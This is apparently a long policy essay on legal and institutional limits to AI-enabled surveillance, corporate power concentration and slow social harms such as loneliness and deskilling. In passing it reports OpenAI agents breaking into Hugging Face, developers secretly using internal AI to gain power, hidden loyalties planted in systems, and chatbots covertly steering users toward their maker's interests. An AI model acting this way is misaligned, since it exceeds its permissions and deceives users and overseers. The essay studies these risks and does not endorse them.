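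Data protection authorities can act against AI surveillance under existing laws. Sweden's authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 because officers had used face recognition from the American company Clearview AI without a proper legal basis. Foreign suppliers are harder to control. France's authority fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not complied.

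Intelligence services are even harder to check. A think tank called interface advises their European oversight bodies to review search logs regularly, examine why agencies use commercial data, and report on data purchases as fully as the law allows.

### British intelligence agencies

Britain has left the EU, so the AI Act does not bind its government. In November 2026 the campaign group Privacy International published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a study of how Britain's intelligence agencies use AI. The study concludes that the agencies can probably use AI to assess people's sentiments, map their relationships, predict their movements and pick out targets. It also finds that the government has exempted the agencies from many of its rules on AI.

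Because the study had to rely on leaks, public statements and vague procurement notices, many of its conclusions are tentative. It is stronger evidence of how little outsiders can check than of any particular abuse.

The agencies acknowledge in general terms that they use AI. In 2024 the heads of MI6 and the CIA wrote that their agencies used it to summarise material, generate ideas and find important information in large amounts of data. British officials point to strict controls on surveillance. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister and then an independent judicial commissioner must approve the most intrusive warrants. The commissioners' inspectors can examine secret files, so they may see what the agencies hide from the public.

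These controls apply mainly when an agency collects or keeps data, while AI mostly changes what the agency can do with data it already has. A warrant that a commissioner approved when analysts could read 1% of the material may have very different consequences once software can read all of it. In 2024 Parliament also created a lighter procedure for large datasets in which people expect little or no privacy, such as some public records, after a 2023 review for the government found the existing rules too burdensome for them. The change makes it easier to train AI on harmless public data, but combining many such datasets can reveal a great deal about one person.

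### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can try to set a limit that the law does not. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from the later court opinion:

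- January 2026: Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts.
- 24 February: he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that term. The company refused two days later.
- 3 March: Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk".
- 6 March: the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

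The Pentagon had used two different laws against Anthropic. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems was a national security risk, Bot Mutiny reports.

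Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

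The main argument against Anthropic is that a company should not set public policy. Voters cannot remove a chief executive as they can a president, and a firm that can veto surveillance could also veto a legitimate military operation. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, takes the ruling to mean that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions might interfere with essential operations.

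The argument for Anthropic is that a contract may be the only limit on surveillance where the law sets none. US law does not clearly stop an agency from buying data on millions of Americans and having a model analyse it, so a contract that permits "any lawful use" could allow this. A company that declines to help is deciding how customers may use its product, and the government can still buy from another company.

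Both arguments are compatible with the Pentagon choosing another supplier. The designation went further by also keeping contractors from building Claude into the department's systems. Anthropic argues that this exposes other US companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Contracts are a weak limit on state surveillance even without such penalties. A government needs only one willing supplier. If five companies could do the work and each independently had a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse is about 3%. A government could also download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement. And a company can drop its restrictions when it needs the business.

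Congress could ban the mass analysis of purchased data about Americans. Permission for "any lawful use" of an AI model would then exclude such analysis, whichever company supplied the model.

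## Who can limit concentrated power and protect users

Limits on state surveillance do little about a company that becomes powerful through ordinary business, for example by buying a rival or by funding a developer that must then rent its computers. Competition authorities can intervene in several ways:

- Mergers: they can block a takeover or ask a court to do so. US law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition.
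- Partnerships: they can demand contracts and internal documents, and can review an investment as a merger if it gives the investor enough control.
- Access: they can seek an order that makes a dominant company share data with rivals or make its products work with theirs, which is called interoperability.

### Competition cases in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services, and the investors could see sensitive technical and business information. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but they warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to change supplier and for other start-ups to get computing capacity.

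Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019, but it had not gained the further control that would have counted as a merger.

Authorities have had more success protecting rivals' access to users and data. In September 2025 a US judge, who had earlier found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, barred it from exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini chatbot and ordered it to share some search data with rivals. Google appealed. In December 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Meta unfairly shut rival chatbots out of WhatsApp and whether Google used publishers' articles in its AI answers on unfair terms. All three cases rely on a company's existing dominance in search or messaging, so a frontier developer without such dominance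 would be harder to act against.

The OECD advises authorities to follow AI markets in real time and to examine partnerships as closely as takeovers. It warns that acting early may hamper innovation, while acting late may mean concentration is already entrenched. It also wants competition authorities to work with energy regulators, because electricity, like chips, can become a bottleneck.

### Why low prices don't settle who has power

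Authorities usually judge a merger by whether it harms customers, for example through higher prices, lower quality or less innovation. Kenworthy writes in *Competition policy* that by the 1950s supporters of strict enforcement had shifted their focus from protecting small businesses to consumer welfare.

Suppose a cloud company buys an AI developer, and prices fall by 5% because the two no longer add separate markups. The merged company also runs the chatbot that half the country's voters use and the software in most ministries. The lower price counts in favour of the merger, but the company's influence over voters and ministries does not count against it.

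The campaigner Barry Lynn told the US Senate that monopoly threatens democracy by putting control in few hands and suppressing the debate people need to fight it. Mark Meador, then an FTC commissioner, argues in *Antitrust Policy for the Conservative* that it is "the exercise of power, not its origin, that can threaten liberty". A writer in the magazine *Reason* objects that Meador does not explain why market power is morally like political power.

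That objection is strong where customers can easily leave a company, because leaving a state is harder. It is weaker where the state itself relies on AI from a few companies. But a political test would be open to abuse, because officials could block mergers by their critics and approve those by their friends. Britain has a narrow test of this kind, which lets ministers intervene in mergers between news companies to preserve a range of voices.

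### Proposals to spread or check power

Governments could own computing capacity and lend it to universities and small companies, so that fewer of them depend on large cloud companies. Britain and the United States already do this for researchers. The main objection is that public programmes are too small. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100, which gives it about 0.3% of the computing capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Public programmes also buy their chips from Nvidia, the dominant supplier, and the government decides who may use them.

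Open-weight models let a customer leave a developer without losing access to AI. The OECD says they also lower the cost of entry and make models more transparent, but it warns that a company can use open software to draw customers towards its other products. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) adds that open models do little to spread power if the best closed models stay ahead or if only rich companies can afford to run the open ones.

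A government could also buy its AI from several suppliers, so that no single company could plant a hidden loyalty in every system. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But having several suppliers does little to check the government itself, and probably made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Anthropic.

Outside auditors could watch how developers use unreleased AI. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) worry that a company could use such systems to gather economic and political power without anyone noticing. They recommend limiting which staff can use the most capable systems, setting up an internal oversight board and telling selected government agencies what the systems can do. They also examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually cover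 internal use, so some regulators may not need new powers.

Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Because this arrangement is voluntary, the company can end it or keep its most sensitive projects out of view. California's law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the law defines such risks by mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, so a quiet gain in political influence would not count.

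AI that refuses illegal orders would limit the power of officials as well as companies. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes giving Congress a say over major government AI systems, loosely modelled on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. Legislators could then demand evidence that a system obeys the law before it replaces soldiers or civil servants. The proposal is untested and offers little protection when the president's party controls Congress and wants the system approved.

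### Collective bargaining over data

Vincent and colleagues propose that writers, researchers and other producers of information bargain collectively with AI companies. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of its value goes to whoever can collect and process it at scale. A trusted organisation could negotiate for many producers at once, over both payment and how the AI company may use their data.

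A simple model shows why numbers matter. Suppose a developer could license the archives of 100 publishers. The archives overlap heavily, so n of them are worth

£100 million × (n/100)^0.1 a year.

A single publisher that withholds its archive costs the developer only about £0.1 million, so the 100 publishers bargaining separately can threaten combined losses of £10 million. They can threaten the full £100 million if they all withhold their archives together.

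Competition law may treat sellers who agree on a price as an illegal cartel, so Vincent and colleagues want authorities to create a "safe harbor" for such groups. A harder problem is that the buyer may refuse to deal. In 2023 Canada passed a law to make large platforms bargain with news outlets. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, which a collective distributes, but Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. High licence fees could also strengthen the largest AI companies, since small developers might be unable to pay them.

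### What the EU's code of practice makes developers assess

The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider a list of examples of other risks and decide which are systemic and could come from their model.

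| Long-run harm | Treatment in the code |
|---|---|
| Manipulation of beliefs or behaviour on a large scale | Always assess |
| Loss of control over a model | Always assess, but this means a model that people cannot direct or shut down, not gradual disempowerment |
| Power concentration, and harm to privacy, democratic processes or public mental health | Consider, then assess in full only if the developer judges the risk to be systemic and linked to its model |
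| Loss of skills and relationships | Not among the examples |

A developer therefore decides whether its own growing power is a systemic risk, even though it has an interest in answering no. Power concentration also depends on how a company uses and sells a model, which tests of the model alone would not reveal.

The AI Act separately requires these developers to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and suggests this may be partly because the duty's legal scope is unclear. Like an incident database, the duty is likely to miss slow harms.

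### When safety rules protect large companies

Measures that make AI safer can also concentrate power. Licences may be too expensive for all but rich companies. Secrecy keeps dangerous models away from competitors as well as criminals, and the OECD warns that selective access to the best models can favour large companies in cloud services, cyber security and finance. A pause that applies to all developers preserves the leading developer's position. Open release spreads power, but it also gives more people the ability to attack computer systems, and nobody can later stop them.

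This conflict is at the centre of a dispute over US legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier developers with five parts. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
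2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine the models. The government can block a release, internal use or training if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, developers might have to wait before using a much more capable model to build the next one.
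5. The law moderates how fast AI advances across the industry.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report a suggested wait of 60 to 90 days. They also quote David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, who responded by calling the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Sacks argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell only one family of models, but that companies making many small custom models cannot.

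The figures support his argument if the rules apply to small companies. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue, at the annual rate of $30 billion it reached in early 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $40 million a year.

Much then depends on who must comply. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces an earlier post in which Sacks criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and Sacks predicted that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A start-up that uses a tenth of that amount now and doubles it every year would exceed the threshold in a little over three years. But this is an argument for a better threshold rather than for no law.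 California's law reserves its heaviest duties for developers that exceed 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year.

Amodei argues that voluntary restraint fails if even one company defects. He also opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to shield itself would have little reason to ask for either. Anthropic might still gain from the rules, and Sacks has long invested in start-ups, so their motives do not settle whether Amodei or Sacks is right.

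Exempting small developers also carries a risk. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models, particularly those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. If a small developer releases a model that can break into hospital systems, the developer's low earnings do not reduce the harm to the hospitals.

The waiting period could either protect the leading developer or hold it back. If the rule applied only to models well ahead of everyone else's, the leader would wait while its rivals caught up, which would weaken the advantage of using AI to build better AI. If every developer had to wait after reaching a given level of ability, the leader would finish waiting first and could keep its lead.

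The power to block models also shifts control from companies to the government. That would help against a company that planned to use a model secretly for its own ends. But officials might also withhold permission from a company they wanted to punish, which seems plausible after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The mandatory tests he outlines would cover biology, cyber security, loss of control and other national security risks, but he does not list power concentration among them.

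A government could reduce the conflict between safety and competition by paying for safety tests, so that start-ups would not have to bear the fixed cost.

### Consumer protection

The FTC can also act against companies that harm their users, because it enforces a law that forbids deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

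In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. It opened a broader investigation of AI companies in summer 2026. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) summarises reports that the agency is looking into unfair or deceptive acts and could seek civil penalties. That October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). An investigation does not establish that a company did anything wrong.

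The FTC also proposed in July 2026 to treat some slanted chatbots as false advertising. It argues that companies market chatbots as helpful, so users expect the most accurate answers possible, and a developer probably deceives them if it steers answers towards another goal without disclosing that goal. The proposal could cover a chatbot that quietly promotes its maker's interests.

Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), an opinion piece, replies that the proposal does not identify any consumer who was deceived and that the US Constitution protects such choices as a form of editing. Its example is a Catholic chatbot that might break the rule by promising the truth and giving Catholic answers. The government would also help decide which answers are accurate, so a rule meant to stop companies from slanting public debate could give an administration a way to do so.

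### Product liability and rules for minors

Product liability lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product. The person generally has to show that the defect caused the injury. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion chatbot platforms, although a settlement creates no precedent. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a directive that treats software as a product and covers medically recognised damage to mental health, which would not normally include sadness or a lost friendship.

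Several American states have passed laws on companion chatbots:

- California requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours and remind the user that it is not human. People whom a violation injures can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.
- New York requires a similar procedure, and reminders for users of all ages. The state's attorney general enforces the law.
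- Connecticut has also passed a law, SB 5, which Mills groups with the other two as a constraint on companion platforms.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, and argues that age checks and blanket bans have proved ineffective on social media. Bans could also cut children off from useful tools. Age checks can threaten privacy, because a company that must identify children may ask every adult for an identity document. But without some check, a rule for minors protects only those who admit their age. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million partly because its age checks were inadequate.

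Nearly 100 bills could also produce conflicting rules that a small company would struggle to follow. Mowshowitz would accept a federal law that overrides state rules on child safety, but not one that overrides state rules on frontier models.

### Whether these tools can reach a slow, widespread loss

Laws about injury work best when one person suffers a serious harm with a clear cause. Suppose instead that 10% of people would become severely lonely without using a certain chatbot, and 13% would if they used it. Among 10 million users, the chatbot would make 300,000 more people severely lonely. But for any one severely lonely user, the chance that the chatbot was the cause would be only 3/13, or about 23%.

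Civil courts usually ask whether a product more likely than not caused an injury. If a product multiplies a risk by R, the chance that it caused a particular injury is (R − 1)/R, which exceeds one half only when R is greater than 2. Here R is 1.3, so all 300,000 people could lose their cases. A class action would let them share the legal costs, but they would usually still have to show that the product caused their injuries.

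Tobacco companies defeated most individual smokers' claims for decades. American states then sued to recover what they had spent treating smokers, which they could estimate from population statistics. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their advertising. A state could try the same approach if chatbots raised its spending on mental health, but it would need much better evidence than exists now. Researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer more than 40 years before the tobacco settlement.

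Under a policy dating from 1980, the FTC can count a small harm to a large number of people as substantial. Emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair under the same policy, so the agency could more easily pursue an app that wasted users' money than one that weakened their friendships.

Loss of skill is harder still, because users get the help they asked for and may never notice what they have failed to learn. Professional regulators can respond without waiting for a victim to sue. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, after flight data showed a rise in manual flying errors. Medical regulators could similarly require doctors to practise without AI. No regulator has comparable responsibility for the general public's judgement or friendships.

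## Who studies these harms and which expertise is missing

Before a medical regulator made doctors practise without AI, it would want evidence that their skills were fading. Psychologists could test the doctors, but separating the effect of AI from a change in patients would take an economist's methods. Most long-run harms need several fields in this way:

| Field | What it can establish | What it tends to miss |
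|---|---|---|
| Economics | How much of a change AI caused, for example by comparing cities that adopted it at different times | Losses that nobody prices or counts, such as influence over a government |
| Political science | What keeps regimes in power and why coups succeed or fail | How a regime would behave without human soldiers and officials, since no past case exists |
| Sociology and history | How people adopted or resisted earlier technologies, which accounts of gradual decline tend to neglect | How large a future effect will be |
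| Psychology | What a chatbot does to the beliefs and behaviour of its users | Effects that take years or reach people who don't use it |
| Public health | How common a harm is in a whole population and who is most at risk | Harms without a diagnosis, such as poorer judgement |
| Law | Who may stop a harm and what a victim has to prove | Harms that break no law |
| Computer science | What a system can do and how often it fails | What people and institutions will do with it |

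Several of these fields bear on whether robot soldiers would make a coup easier, but none covers the whole question. Political scientists have studied hundreds of coups, all of which depended on human soldiers. Computer scientists can test whether a model refuses an unlawful order, but they need lawyers to say which orders are unlawful when a president and a court disagree.

### The International AI Safety Report

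In 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in Britain asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and more than 100 experts contributed to it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and companies including Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed drafts, but the writers decided the content. The report summarises evidence and does not recommend policies.

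The report covers two systemic risks, to jobs and to human autonomy. It cites an estimate that AI could do or assist with tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. Studies of the United States and Denmark found no link between AI and total employment, although other studies found fewer jobs for beginners in occupations exposed to AI. The effects are easier to see in particular kinds of work. Demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. Economists disagree about AI's future effect on jobs partly because they differ on whether new kinds of work will appear.

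Bengio and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean people's ability to form their own goals and act on them. They describe an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. They also cite the Polish colonoscopy study, but they give the fall in detection as about 6%. Detection actually fell by 6 percentage points, a relative drop of about a fifth.

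They call it highly speculative that such individual losses could add up to damage across society, and note that little research has followed chatbot users for long. Public health researchers know how to run long-term studies. The Framingham Heart Study enrolled 5,209 residents of a Massachusetts town in 1948, and decades of follow-up helped show that high blood pressure and cholesterol raise the risk of heart disease. This expertise is scarce, and it is needed urgently because a similar study of AI would have to start before almost everyone used it heavily.

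The first edition, in 2025, had sections on privacy and market concentration. The second focuses on risks from the most capable AI and leaves broader concerns such as privacy to others, including the UN. The second edition has no section on power concentration, although its writers include Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote about AI-enabled coups, and Raymond Douglas, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*.

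### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July, after about three months of work. United Nations (2026) announced that a comprehensive report would follow in 2027.

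The panel warns that AI lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations person by person, and that the concentration of computing and data creates a risk of authoritarianism. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Both warnings are only a few lines long and rely on other people's research. The panel acknowledges gaps in its knowledge, including how individual conversations with AI add up to effects on public knowledge and social cohesion. It also finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models.

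The General Assembly restricted the panel to non-military uses of AI, so it cannot examine how an automated army might help a ruler. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (United Nations, 2026) describes the panel's first thematic brief, which dealt with the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The panel's suggested topics for later briefs include child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of governance, but not surveillance or power concentration.

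Panel members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund helped pay for the work. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties are a reason to check the panel's judgements about those companies, though its preliminary report criticises the concentration of AI in a few firms.

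The official bodies also overlap. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the advisory board of Britain's AI Security Institute, which helps run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. Two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to that report. Any agreement among the three bodies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

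### Government institutes and outside groups

The AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

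One team at the AI Security Institute studies societal resilience, meaning how well society can withstand and recover from harm. The institute's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the team's four priorities: overreliance on AI for critical decisions such as managing energy grids, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and financial instability. The team chose serious harms that it believes it can track and reduce. That is sensible for a small team, but it favours harms that researchers already know how to measure. The institute also funds outside work, including 20 projects announced in *Strengthening AI Resilience*, with grants of up to £200,000 each.

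Its position in government makes the institute a poor judge of state surveillance. Its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications. That experience is useful for security research, but outsiders could reasonably doubt the institute's assessment of GCHQ's own programmes. Other kinds of organisation have different strengths:

| Organisation | What it adds | Main limit |
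|---|---|---|
| University groups, such as MIT FutureTech | They choose their own questions and publish their methods | They depend on grants and on data that others release |
| Civil-liberties organisations, such as Privacy International and the ACLU | They investigate secret surveillance through lawsuits, leaks and public records | They campaign for a cause and see only some of the cases |
| Think tanks, such as Forethought | They can examine harms that have not happened yet | They rely on arguments and scenarios that data cannot yet test |
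| Teams inside AI companies | They can study millions of real conversations | Their employer controls the data and what they publish |

Some of the best evidence comes from combining these strengths. Researchers from the AI Security Institute and several universities collaborated on the persuasion experiment with 76,977 people, which required enough compute to train persuasive models and enough experience with survey experiments to measure the effect.

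### Who holds the data

Companies hold the records of how people use AI, and governments hold the records of whom they watch. The organizations best able to measure these harms may therefore lose money or power if they find them.

A company can mislead the public without falsifying anything. Suppose a chatbot lowers students' exam scores by 5 points, and the company runs many honest studies, each with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 5 points. If it publishes only the half that found a fall of less than 5 points, the average published fall will be about

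5 − 0.8 × 5 = 1 point.

The company could avoid this by announcing every study in advance and publishing all the results.

In December 2025 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that at least two people had left its economic research team partly for this reason. But OpenAI has also released unwelcome figures. Bengio and colleagues cite its estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or about 490,000 people, show signs of a crisis such as psychosis or mania.

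Outsiders often have to rely on company data. The International AI Safety Report's map of AI use by country draws largely on Microsoft's records of Windows users. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 leading AI agents and found that most developers share little about safety, evaluations or effects on society. The AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* therefore analysed 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents. These tools reveal a lot about what agents can do, but not what agents do inside companies that build their own tools.

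Access to a model before its release does not solve this problem either, because it shows what the model can do rather than what happens to its users. Researchers have more experience of getting usage records from social media companies:

- Data releases: in 2018 Facebook promised academics data on the links its users shared, through a scheme called Social Science One. The main dataset arrived in 2020, and in 2021 Facebook admitted that it had left out about half of its US users.
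- Joint research: Meta worked with 17 outside academics on experiments during the 2020 US election. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, considered the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta controlled the data.
- Legal rights: since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines under the EU's Digital Services Act. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Act's access rules cover a chatbot only if it counts as one of these services.
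- Donations: *WildChat* (2024) collected a million conversations by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their records. People who accept such an offer may not be typical users.

Legal rights of access are the most promising option because they do not depend on a company's goodwill. A law for chatbots could let outside researchers choose the question, run their analysis on the company's computers and publish whatever they found. The conversations would stay on those computers, which matters because removing names does not reliably protect people's privacy.

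State records are harder to obtain. Inspectors with security clearance can read secret files but publish little about them. Economists learned about police face recognition in China from published contracts. This method would fail if the police stopped publishing them.

### Present harms and extreme risks

Researchers who study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions or wrongful arrests, often object to the attention that extinction receives. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people can care about both, and about the connections between them.

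This reply is incomplete if money and officials' time are scarce. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) therefore tests the objection step by step. One version of the objection is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distracts from present harms. But ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and the resulting boom may have caused the talk of extinction rather than the reverse. More investment also need not reduce attention to present harms. The paper gives more weight to the possibility that technology executives distract from these harms when they resist regulation and propose to regulate themselves.

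*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 10,800 people read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout the experiments, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

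That is good evidence that people don't simply trade one worry for another. But reading a few headlines is a mild treatment, and a regulator has to divide a fixed budget, while a person can take on a new worry without giving up an old one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

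Some official agendas have narrowed. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the new name reflected a concern with crime and national security, so the change does not show that talk of extinction narrowed the agenda.

### The harms in between

Long-run harms short of extinction fit neither camp well. They are too gradual or uncertain for many researchers of present harms, and too mild for many researchers of extinction. The official bodies cover them unevenly:

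| Body | State surveillance | Power concentration | Skills, judgement and relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | No section | No section | A section on autonomy |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | A brief warning | A brief warning, with military uses excluded | Covered, with large gaps in the evidence |
| AI Security Institute, resilience team | Not a priority | Not a priority | Overreliance and emotional dependence are priorities |

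The complaint is therefore fairer for surveillance and power than for social decline. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio himself says the media and the public give too little attention to the use of AI to preserve monopolies or hold on to political power. Governments fund or appoint all three bodies, and may be less keen to investigate their own power than people's dependence on chatbots.

Many economists study monopoly and many political scientists study dictatorship, but little work connects their knowledge to what AI may soon be able to do. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that AI safety should not draw a sharp line between catastrophic and other harms. Dropping that line would make such work easier to fund and publish. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* offers one way to connect research on the two kinds of harm, by tracing how present harms could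 make a later catastrophe more likely. However, it leaves the size of those effects to future research, and it gives researchers no reason to study a harm that lasts for a century without leading to catastrophe.
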